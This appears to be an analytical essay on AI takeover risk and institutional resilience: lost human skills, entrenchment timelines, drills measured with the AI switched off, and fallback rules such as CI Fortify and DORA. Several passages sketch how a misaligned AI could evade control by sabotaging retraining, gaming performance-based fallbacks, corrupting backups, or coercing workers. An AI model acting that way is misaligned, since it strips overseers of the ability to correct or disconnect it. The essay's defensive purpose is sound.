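In the worst case they describe, people prefer to leave a task to AI, can no longer do it themselves, and deny that they have lost anything. Such people would not vote for a budget to get the skill back, even if it could still be recovered slowly.

### Celestial navigation and Fogbank

Governments have rebuilt lost skills before, and two US cases are well enough documented to give some idea of the time and cost.

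Sailors can find a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant. The US Navy largely stopped teaching this once satellites could do the job. According to the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), its university training programme dropped the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy removed it in 2006. But the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the Academy had cut the full class in the late 1990s and that training in the fleet ended in 2006, so the subject may have disappeared in stages.

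The Navy came to regret dropping celestial navigation because an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation. It resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011, as TheBlaze (2015) reported, and planned to bring it back for enlisted sailors in 2016. The Naval Academy started teaching celestial navigation again in the summer of 2015, for three hours within a larger navigation course. The class of 2017 would be the first in years to graduate with a basic knowledge of it.

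Most of what the Navy needed had survived elsewhere. A standard textbook was in its fifteenth edition. An instructor, Captain Timothy Tisch, offered the Academy his teaching materials, according to ExecutiveGov. The Academy's sailing team still navigated by the stars in a race to Bermuda. Arneson gives no cost, but adding three hours to an existing course cannot have been expensive. Three hours will teach a student how the method works, but a captain who lost satellite navigation in a war would want someone with far more practice.

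Fogbank, a material that the United States needs for the W76 nuclear warhead carried on submarines, was much harder to recover. The government made it in the 1980s, then in the 1990s closed the facilities and dismantled all but a small pilot plant. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. By then it no longer knew how to make the material, because it had kept few records and almost all the staff with that expertise had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's auditors.

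NNSA recognised the danger at the start and sensibly planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look into a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, NNSA did not use the pilot plant as intended, and it left the substitute until a late stage. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule, after spending $69 million on problems making Fogbank. Fox News, quoting the auditors, reported that the Navy had to put off replacing the warheads on its submarines from April 2008 to April 2009.

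| | Celestial navigation | Fogbank |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | about 2000–2006 | 1990s |
| Work on restoring it | classes resume in 2015 | programme begins in 2000 |
| First result | graduates of 2017 | refurbished warhead in September 2008 |
| Time taken | about 2 years | about 8 years |
| Official cost | none given | $69 million for production problems |
| What had survived | textbook, teachers, some practice | a few records, a pilot plant |

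The $69 million covers only what went wrong, so the full cost of Fogbank was presumably higher. But forgetting was only one cause of the delay. GAO blamed an unrealistic construction schedule, disagreements about safety rules and a programme manager without enough authority. NNSA has had similar trouble with projects that involve no lost knowledge. By June 2025, its major building projects were $4.8 billion over budget and a combined 30 years late, according to a later GAO report. A better-run agency might have remade Fogbank in five or six years.

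In another case, NNSA never regained the lost capacity. The B61 bomb needed a plastic that the agency no longer made, and NNSA went $11 million over budget trying to develop a substitute, without success. It finished refurbishing the bombs on time only because the military relaxed a requirement, the stockpile shrank, leaving about two thirds fewer bombs to refurbish, and NNSA found a finite supply of the original plastic in decommissioned bombs it was dismantling.

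These cases fit poorly with the idea that institutions never choose to rebuild. Both institutions rebuilt once they saw a need, and the Navy did so before anything had gone wrong. But people wrote about these cases because the skill came back. Cases where an institution lost a skill and never missed it are likely to go unreported.

### Rebuilding with an opponent

Nobody tried to stop the Navy or NNSA from rebuilding their lost abilities, whether by hiding the navigation textbooks or destroying the remaining Fogbank records. Both institutions could announce what they were doing, make mistakes, and start again.

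They also had a working substitute throughout. Ships went on using satellites while students learned to navigate by the stars, and the old W76 warheads stayed on the submarines while engineers struggled with the new ones, so the years of work did little harm. Defenders trying to recover from dependence on a misaligned AI would have no safe substitute. They would have to either leave the AI running, in which case it could watch them rebuild, or switch it off and do without it until they finished.

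An AI that already did much of an institution's work could quietly slow the rebuilding of a lost ability. It could advise the finance department that the training was poor value, or misfile the old manuals. If instructors used it to prepare lessons for new operators, it could include a procedure that fails under pressure. None of this would look like an attack, and some would look like the ordinary mismanagement that delayed Fogbank by a year.

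In the earlier power grid example, training new engineers takes two years, about as long as the Academy needed, so the country has until 2032 to start training them. If the skill were as hard to restore as Fogbank was, the country would have to start by 2026, four years before the last of the old engineers retired. People would surely work faster in an emergency than NNSA did in peacetime, but only if they knew there was an emergency.

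## Would a capable enough AI win whatever the defenders had kept?

If an AI can entrench itself faster than even the best-prepared institution can respond, preparation will not stop it. A power company could rehire its night shift and practise running the network by hand every month, and still lose to an AI that needed only an hour to secure its position. In that case, the date of a takeover depends on when AI becomes that capable, not on which skills and fallbacks the defenders have kept.

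A related argument appears in *Irretrievability* (4 May 2026), a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of superintelligent AI. He argues that humanity will get only one attempt at building it, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody alive to try again. In his account, the danger begins when the world contains enough machine superintelligence to kill everyone if it tried. That is a condition on what AI can do, and he does not make it depend on how many skills people have kept. (He does not claim that AI would win instantly, and complains that critics often think he does.)

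One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982, engineers sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates and was lost for good. The engineers had prepared a way to correct mistakes from Earth, but they could not use it to fix a mistake that broke the correction system itself. A misaligned AI would have a reason to break such systems on purpose.

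Another example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929. By 1940 France was much better prepared than it had been for the previous war. Its commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forests, which would give them time to move troops. The Germans came through too quickly for that, and France fell. Well-prepared defenders can therefore lose, but this doesn't mean their preparation was useless. Some French war games had suggested that Germany might come that way, and if commanders had taken them seriously and stationed more troops there, the same German army might have failed.

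Yudkowsky also doubts that people can learn enough from beating weaker systems. Any test that people are sure to survive must involve an AI that could not have killed them, and he compares this to lending someone ten dollars to see whether to trust them with a billion. By this reasoning, the fact that Hugging Face expelled OpenAI's agents is weak evidence that defenders could expel a much more capable AI that was trying to stay.

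Some readers replied that an AI attempting a takeover may also get only one attempt, as both sides in a war do. That is true of a single AI, but others could try after it failed, and people would have to defeat them all. If people have a 95 per cent chance of defeating each AI, and the attempts are independent, their chance of defeating ten in a row is about 60 per cent.

### When response capacity decides the outcome

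The objection is correct for an AI that is fast enough. But suppose, as in the freight example, that well-prepared defenders need 9 days to stop an AI and dependent ones need 25. An AI that can entrench itself in two days beats both, and one that needs 40 days loses to both. If an AI needs between 9 and 25 days, the winner depends on how much response capacity the defenders have kept.

How long AI stays in that middle range depends on how quickly its time to entrench falls. If that time halves every h months, AI passes through the range in h × log₂(25/9) months, or about 1.5h months. The table also shows what happens if the best-prepared defenders cut their own time to one day.

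| Time to entrench halves every | Length of middle range if the best defenders need 9 days | If they need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 19 months |
| 1 year | 18 months | 4.6 years |
| 4 years | 5.9 years | 18.6 years |

Each time the best defenders halve their response time, they extend the range by one halving period, which is four months if progress is fast and four years if it is slow. A country that needs two years to train engineers would gain little from starting if progress is fast, but a lot if it is slow.

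Nobody has measured how fast the time to entrench is falling. The closest substitute is probably the AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI can do doubles every 4.7 months, but hacking is only part of entrenchment. Progress may also come in jumps, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the institute's hardest simulated network. If one new model cut the time to entrench from 40 days to two, AI would skip the middle range.

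The range also depends on how fast people can respond, though they can sometimes set up a response in advance. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, regulators brought in circuit breakers that stop trading automatically. A power company could likewise install a device that automatically cuts an AI's access if the AI exceeds a set limit. This works only if the limit covers what the AI actually does and the AI can't disable the device.

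Treating the AI's capability and the defenders' capacity to respond as separate is also a simplification. A better AI is faster, and people also hand more work to it. In Park and colleagues' model of lost skill, the tipping point is a level of AI capability. So even where the defenders' slowness decides the outcome, better AI could be the reason they slowed down.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power (the ability to change one's surroundings), and think people can prevent a capable AI from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe.

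Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a new method does nothing until somebody turns it into a product and organisations change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old.

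A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a good example of why caution is reasonable. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it relied on diagnoses that doctors had made.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have decades to adapt, and resilience can keep pace with AI. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They also suggest many ways to keep control, including audits, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. They have little faith in requiring a person to approve every decision, because the person either approves decisions without really checking them or makes the firm too slow to compete. The software company whose engineers approved more and more changes without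 comment seems to have had the first problem.

Slow adoption gives people time to prepare, but they may not use it. Electricity took nearly 40 years from the first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Hospitals bought generators, but most other users came to depend on electricity without a backup, and hardly any factory could now run without it.

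AI can also cause harm before it is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Their essay also leaves out military AI, so it does not cover the Pentagon's trouble removing Claude. The slow rise in US firms' use of AI fits their account better.

AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote from a machine-learning conference in Seoul, defends the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. With that exception, the framework no longer conflicts with the fast-entrenchment objection. The objection concerns what happens after such a discontinuity, so the remaining disagreement is over whether one is coming.

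### How long will AI need people?

No matter how quickly an AI can break into computers, it still runs on chips in buildings that people power and repair. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for the end of that reliance, calling AI self-sufficient once it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

This would require physical industry as well as software. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described robots that maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and construct buildings to house the chips. The AI would also have to find new materials as old ones ran out and protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. She thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

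Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on robots and self-driving cars, thinks it will take much longer for AI to stop needing humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra compared their forecasts. Lee's median was 50 years. He put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

His doubts come from watching simpler machines. Six years before the interview, he saw small robots delivering lunches at a university and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still weren't. Humanoid robots also don't have hands as good as a human's, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would cost too much to keep repairing. He pointed out that chip factories depend on unwritten knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. He thought that if everyone in the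 industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the textbooks.

Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited mainly by their brains, which are improving quickly. A very capable AI might also invent tiny machines that copy themselves, as living cells do, and so not need ordinary robots. Lee's examples are good evidence that physical industries change slowly, but they come from a time when people did the engineering.

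She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI running. An AI that killed everyone now would therefore destroy itself. But an AI could take over without being self-sufficient, by paying, deceiving or threatening people into working for it. This gets easier as the number of workers it needs falls. To control tens of millions of workers, it would have to run something like a country, but if it needed only a few hundred, it might find enough willing helpers.

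### Two dependences

People and AI can depend on each other, and either dependence can grow without the other shrinking. Cotra illustrated this with farming in another post on Planned Obsolescence. If farmers gave up all their machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90 per cent, but they would fall by 100 per cent if the farmers disappeared and left the machines behind.

| | AI needs people | AI can do without people |
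|---|---|---|
| People can do without AI | People can switch it off and wait | People can fight it without losing essential services |
| People need AI | Each can do the other great harm | Only people face collapse if the two separate |

The timing of these changes therefore matters. Suppose a country can no longer do without AI by 2031. If AI stops needing people in 2036, the two depend on each other for five years. If that happens in 2076, roughly Lee's median, they depend on each other for 45 years, and people have much longer to build fallbacks while the AI still has a reason to keep them alive.

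A confrontation during those years would resemble a siege, in which it matters who can hold out longer. Suppose people have food for 10 days without AI, while the data centres can run for 60 days without technicians. The AI can outlast the people, but if the technicians starve too, it will fail a few weeks later, so it may be reluctant to risk a confrontation. But if it needs only 10,000 people, it could feed them and let everyone else go hungry. Most people would then lose the protection of being needed long before AI became fully self-sufficient.

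People can also be necessary to an AI without having much ability to stop it safely. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, such as carrying boxes to a robot. He agreed that AI could in theory run a society through people who wore cameras and took instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. If those workers all walked out, they would hurt the AI, but they could not keep the factories or the water supply going afterwards because they would know only what they had heard through the earpieces.

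Cotra's own forecast combines both routes, with AI becoming extraordinarily capable and people also handing it their armies. On Planned Obsolescence, she estimated that AI could do AI research without people, however badly, within a couple of years, and that about three years after that people would only slow the research down. AI could then learn to run the whole chain from mines to data centres. By the time people were a hindrance there too, she wrote, taking over the world would be "trivial" for AI. But she also expected every country to rely completely on an automated military by then.

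### Losing influence by degrees

A different objection is that there is no single point of no return. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post about the date of AI takeover argued that the point depends on the means of intervening. He gave the example of a falling ball, which a stronger net can catch later in its fall. The last launch date for Ord's asteroid likewise depends on the available technology.

The same reader thought that anyone pessimistic about AI should believe most of the influence is already gone, with some lost when Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem, and some more when OpenAI started. On this view, asking for a single date is a mistake because people lose influence gradually over decades.

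Kokotajlo agreed that the point depends on who is acting, and offered to make it clearer that this was a simplified model. But he had meant to measure loss against the influence people have now, so the point comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". That suits someone choosing a career, who can't change the past, but it works less well as a fixed date. If people's chance of keeping control has already fallen from 80 per cent to 8, someone asking today would put the point at the time when most of that 8 per cent has gone, and someone asking later could move it again.

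Defining the point of no return by a probability avoids this. For example, it could be the date when the chance that people can prevent or undo the loss of control falls below 10 per cent and stays there. Suppose the chance is 80 per cent in 2026, 50 per cent in 2030, 20 per cent in 2032 and 8 per cent in 2034. A 10 per cent threshold then gives a date shortly before 2034, while a 50 per cent threshold gives 2030. If the chance instead fell from 80 per cent to 2 per cent within a year, nearly any threshold would give the same date. The objection is therefore much weaker if influence collapses than if it declines slowly.

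Nobody can estimate these probabilities well yet, and any estimate has to include an assumption about how hard people will try. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post observed that people today are trying to shape outcomes they cannot see, and that they will know more later. The chance of keeping control could also rise if alignment methods improved, even while the defenders' other abilities declined.

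### Staff cuts at CISA

Defenders can lose response capacity even if they don't rely on AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's main civilian cyber defence agency, investigated the attack on Ukraine's grid. It lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, about 1,000 people.

The causes were political. Donald Trump had been hostile to the agency since 2020, when it contradicted his false claims of widespread election fraud, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. Some staff lost their jobs and others took buyouts. The government also dismissed the members of a board that reviewed serious cyberattacks and disbanded a council through which officials worked with infrastructure companies. Companies said their requests for help went unanswered. One industry source doubted that the agency was ready for a major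 conflict in which China activated malware already hidden in American networks.

Some of these critics had reasons to be harsh. Many spoke anonymously, several had left the agency, and two former officials now run a firm that sells services CISA has scaled back. Others thought CISA had grown too fast and needed some cuts. But CISA's acting director admitted similar problems in a memo to staff on 5 November 2025, obtained by Cybersecurity Dive. He wrote that the cuts had limited the agency's ability to support national security, and that about 40 per cent of posts in key areas were vacant.

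The shortage came as AI was getting much better at hacking. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA would normally help policymakers understand how threats were changing, but lacked "the bench strength" to do so. If an AI had exploited this weakness, its capability and CISA's lost capacity would both have contributed, but the defenders' dependence on AI would not have.

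This case weakens the claim that defenders lose their ability to respond mainly through dependence on AI, but not the claim that this ability matters. A government can cut a third of an agency's staff faster than most skills fade. The case also shows that a fallback for AI is only a partial remedy, because a ministry can keep its paper timetables and still lay off the staff who use them. The causes can also combine, since an agency that cannot fill its posts has a strong reason to give the work to AI.

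The cuts have been hard to reverse, though perhaps not as hard as the loss of a skill would be. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said that CISA probably needed around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. In September about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearance. The White House later announced that the agency had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. But the government's 2027 budget proposal, if Congress adopted it, would cut about $700 million and some 900 jobs from the agency, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*.

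New staff will not necessarily know what the old ones knew. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reported that in August, more than a year after most of the departures, Democratic members of Congress asked the government's auditors to examine the damage. The lawmakers wrote that little was known about how the cuts had affected the agency or how it had replaced the lost knowledge.

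## How could the loss be noticed and prevented?

CISA's losses were at least visible in its staff numbers. An institution that hands work to AI may not see any of its figures get worse, because it collects nearly all of them while the AI is running.

Even guidance that warns about lost skills can set targets that don't measure them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA and eight partners, covers the use of AI in the equipment and software that control physical machinery such as pumps and turbines. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. But in its worked example, a company that uses AI to predict generator faults aims for 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and a 10 per cent improvement in how effectively its equipment runs. The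 company could meet all three targets even if its last mechanic who could find a fault without the AI retired that year.

The loss can go unnoticed for longer when the AI is better. If an AI fails every week, staff get weekly practice at working without it, but if it fails once in five years, many of them will leave before they ever have to work without it. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that making AI more accurate does not remove the problem.

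### Measuring with the AI switched off

An institution can check whether it could still disconnect a misaligned AI in time, and then manage without it, by measuring four things without the AI's help:

- how long its service can run safely after the AI stops;
- how long staff need to get a fallback working;
- how long they take to notice a planted fault and decide what to do;
- how many people can do each critical task by hand.

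Suppose a hospital uses an AI to plan beds, check doses and order medicines. Once a year, the staff work from paper for a day while the AI keeps running in the background. One doctor watches its warnings and steps in if a patient is in danger.

| Measurement | 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Average emergency wait, with AI | 150 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Wrong doses per month, with AI | 40 | 25 |
| Time the hospital can run safely after losing the AI | 72 hours | 20 hours |
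| Time to get the paper system working | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| Time to notice a planted fault | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Time to decide to disconnect the AI | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Pharmacists who can run the pharmacy by hand | 14 | 4 |

The hospital publishes only the first two figures, and both have improved. In 2026 the staff could get the paper system working with 60 hours to spare, but by 2029 they would be 16 hours too late. One reason is that the hospital now keeps less medicine in stock, because the AI reorders it every day. Noticing a fault and deciding to disconnect the AI also takes 13 hours instead of 3. If the AI needed 10 hours to entrench itself in the hospital's systems, the staff would be too late even if they could disconnect it instantly once they had decided to.

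The number of pharmacists matters because a drill can succeed by luck. A pharmacy that never closes has 21 eight-hour shifts a week, and four people working five shifts each can cover only 20. A drill on a covered shift might go perfectly, and the managers would not learn that one shift a week has nobody in the building who can do the job.

Detection is the hardest of these to measure well. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 60 to 40 per cent, the hospital would need to plant about 100 faults in each of the years it compared. Few hospitals would do that, but a regulator could combine the results of 20 hospitals that each planted five a year. It would then learn whether hospitals in general were getting worse, though not which ones.

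### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin and colleagues want people in charge to keep a minimum understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They define it separately for each field, job and way of using AI. People are above the threshold if, without help, they can find errors in a plausible answer, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call someone. Excelling at one of these does not make up for failing at another. For example, a pharmacist who spots every wrong dose but carries on when half a patient's records are missing is below the threshold.

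One proposal is to test people regularly without AI. Doctors could review patient charts that contain planted errors, and programmers could diagnose planted bugs. If people fail, the institution should change how they use the AI, narrow their role, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. Otherwise, the person who signs off on the AI's work is there mainly to take the blame.

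The threshold is lower than being able to do the work by hand. Lin and colleagues ask only that doctors understand enough to question a diagnosis, not that they be able to diagnose patients without AI. The threshold therefore covers noticing a problem and deciding what to do, but not keeping a service going. Every pharmacist in the hospital could meet it even if the hospital could not fill its prescriptions on paper.

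A regulator could not enforce the threshold yet. Lin and colleagues give no pass mark or validated test, and they leave it to later research to determine which kinds of understanding fade under which kinds of AI. They say they kept the idea abstract so that each field can fill in the details. That is reasonable for a first proposal, but for now two hospitals could choose very different pass marks and both claim to meet the threshold. It is also unclear how many people in an institution have to pass. Lin and colleagues think understanding partly belongs to a team and its written records, but they do not explain how to measure a team's understanding.

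Sienicki and Sienicki point out that there is no agreed single measure of people's capacity to control AI. A pass mark could still be useful without one. Driving examiners have to decide who passes, even though driving ability probably has no sharp threshold either.

Tests and checks can also become a formality. If an AI asks pharmacists to explain their reasoning before every answer, the pharmacists will soon type the same sentence each time. Lin and colleagues suggest asking only when a case is new, uncertain or serious, and giving staff credit for the time they spend checking.

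### Existing guidance and law

Governments wrote their main guidance on fallbacks with hackers, outages and failing suppliers in mind, but some of it would also help against a misaligned AI.

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to make sure that any process using AI can go back to older automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance when to switch, and their emergency plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. They should also train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, and get suppliers to let them turn AI features off.

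Australia has a more demanding target. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months and still provide critical services. That is about 2,200 hours, compared with the invented hospital's 20. Operators should also prove that they can completely rebuild those systems. The directorate warns that staff will probably have to take over, by hand, any automated work that passes between the isolated systems and other networks, and that some operators may not have enough people.

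Detailed instructions followed in July 2026, in Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with international partners. An operator first works out which systems it needs and how much service its most important customers require. It then maps every connection to those systems, builds places where it can physically cut them, and tests a plan for doing so. In one example, a fictitious electricity company disconnects in five stages:

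1. It blocks remote access for staff working from home.
2. It blocks remote access from its own premises.
3. It cuts the links between its office and control systems.
4. It cuts its less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The directorate recommends testing all the vital systems together, because a test of one may miss something it relies on. For example, a control system might get its clock or staff logins from another network and pass every test until somebody disconnects that network too. The instructions often use "must", but according to a note this means best practice, and operators should check their own country's law for binding requirements.

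CISA launched an American version in May 2026. The agency tells operators to assume that intruders already have some access to their control systems, and to plan to run in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) told hospitals that operators should also practise replacing systems or switching to manual ones. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* adds that operators need to check whether their recovery procedures depend on a licensing server or a business network.

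The American programme also only encourages operators to act, as WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) shows. Particle.news' *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Help Critical Infrastructure Run for Weeks* reports that CISA has begun trial assessments of a few unnamed operators and will expand them as it hires more staff. The cuts of 2025 may slow that expansion.

The European Union has gone furthest, but only for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025. It binds banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. These companies must be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting their business or harming their clients. They must write exit plans, test them, review them regularly and identify alternatives.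 DORA sets no single deadline for leaving a supplier, according to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*.

The law also gives supervisors power over the most important suppliers. If one of them obstructs an inspection, the European Union can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. A supplier with sales of €36.5 billion a year could pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial companies to stop using a supplier. They would probably hesitate if the banks could not work without it, so the usefulness of this power depends on how good the exit plans are.

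| Guidance or law | What operators should be able to do | Binding? | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in operational technology (CISA and partners) | Go back to manual control or older automation | No | Operators |
| CI Fortify, Australia | Run in isolation for three months; rebuild vital systems | No | Operators |
| CI Fortify, United States | Run in isolation for weeks to months; recover | No | Operators; CISA assesses a few |
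| DORA | Leave a technology supplier without disruption | Yes, for EU financial companies | Companies; supervisors inspect some |

Supervisors check compliance with DORA through inspections, which they have held in Spain, Germany, Belgium, Greece and other countries and which cover exit strategies among other things, according to KPMG's *OSIs update for 2026*. The European Central Bank has also put banks through a cyber resilience stress test (Tuominen, 2026, *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks*). Early inspections often found generic, untested exit strategies, according to Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)*. Orbiq has a reason to stress this because it is promoting a better template, but the finding would not be surprising.

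A bank could also pass a well-designed exit test without keeping any human skill. It could leave its supplier without disruption by moving its fraud checks to another company's AI, and nobody on its staff would have to check for fraud by hand.

### The costs of keeping capacity

The most obvious cost is staff. If the hospital had kept the ten pharmacists it lost, at $120,000 each, it would have paid $1.2 million a year for people it did not need on a normal day.

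They would also need practice, which can harm patients if the AI is better than they are. Suppose pharmacists working alone get 3 doses in 1,000 wrong, and pharmacists with the AI get 1 wrong. If the hospital handles 5,000 doses a week and requires pharmacists to handle a fifth of them without the AI, there will be two more errors every week. In Park and colleagues' model, practice on a fifth of tasks still left people with less than a third of full competence.

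The hospital could avoid most of the harm by having pharmacists write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Lin and colleagues recommend a similar method, in which people state their assumptions or aims before the AI helps them. At an extra minute per dose, practicing on 1,000 doses a week would take about 17 hours, but the AI could still catch errors.

Isolation has its own risks. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems miss software updates, are harder to observe from outside, and may pick up malware from the memory sticks staff use to carry data in. These risks are reasons to isolate a system only when necessary, while keeping the ability to do so.

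In a competitive business, even a modest cost may be too much. A freight company with sales of $100 million and profits of $4 million would lose three quarters of its profit if it paid $3 million a year for a fallback. A rival without one could undercut it. If a regulator required every company to have a fallback, customers would pay about 3 per cent more and no domestic company would gain an advantage, though foreign ones might. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) spreads the cost this way among financial companies.

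Companies may also underinvest, like the power company that would not pay for a night shift, because other people get much of the benefit. Suppose ten hospitals in a region could each buy a fallback for $3 million a year. Each fallback would save its own hospital $1 million a year on average and each of the other nine $500,000, because a hospital that can work without AI can take in patients from one that cannot. Each fallback would be worth $5.5 million a year to the region, but no hospital would spend $3 million to save itself $1 million. If all ten bought one, each would be $2.5 million a year better off.

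Fallbacks might have a wider benefit if they discourage a misaligned AI from acting. An influence-seeking AI of the kind Christiano described would keep following the rules as long as people were likely enough to recover, so if enough institutions kept fallbacks, people might never need them. Unused fallbacks would look like waste to an accountant, and any one hospital could cut its own without noticeably changing the country's chance of recovery. If every hospital did the same, the protection would disappear.

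### Plans that assume an accident

Some sensible plans for accidents would fail against a misaligned AI, because it might resist repair in a way that a broken machine does not. CISA and its partners suggest that operators go back to older systems if an AI's performance falls below a set level. This is a good way to catch an AI that malfunctions, but an AI that wanted to keep its position would make sure to perform well.

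Exit plans can rely too much on the supplier's cooperation. DORA requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while its customer moves elsewhere, according to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026). That helps if the supplier has gone out of favour or raised its prices. But if a bank leaves because the supplier's AI is misaligned, that AI would keep handling the bank's records for months and could damage them.

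Ordinary backups have a similar weakness. If an AI has been altering records for a year, last night's copy contains the alterations. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends offline copies that operators have tested and know to be good, because an attacker may have made the usual backups untrustworthy. With a misaligned AI, it is hard to know which copies are good. If the AI was misaligned from the start, people could trust only copies made before it was deployed, or ones they had checked themselves.

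Isolating a system protects it if the danger is outside. Isolation would cut off an AI that a company reaches over the internet, so three months of it would also show whether the staff could manage without that AI. But CISA and its partners note that some modern controllers run small AI models themselves. These do simple jobs such as spotting unusual readings, and nobody expects them to take over anything. But if a company installed a much more capable AI inside the same boundary, it would still be running there after the staff isolated the system.

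The advice on isolation is still a better guide than DORA's exit plans, because officials wrote it with foreign state hackers in mind, who also hide, lie and interfere with repairs. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to treat telephone and internet carriers as "untrusted and potentially hostile", to keep isolation plans on paper, and to arrange emergency communications in advance. Players in RAND's exercises had worried about losing those communications. In Ukraine in 2015, manual control also worked against an opponent.

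An institution can test its plans against an opponent too. Under DORA, certain banks must now let skilled testers attack them every three years, and about 80 banking groups have received notice, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). Three years between tests may be too long. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI can do was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, the tasks would become about 200 times longer between one test and the next.

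The hospital could do something similar cheaply by asking a few of its own staff to play the AI during the annual drill. They might change the phone list, misfile the paper forms, or tell the night shift that the drill is over. The managers would have to plan this on paper and time it with a stopwatch, because an AI that can read the plans or write the report can affect the result. If the paper system takes 36 hours without interference and 60 with it, the managers should plan for 60.
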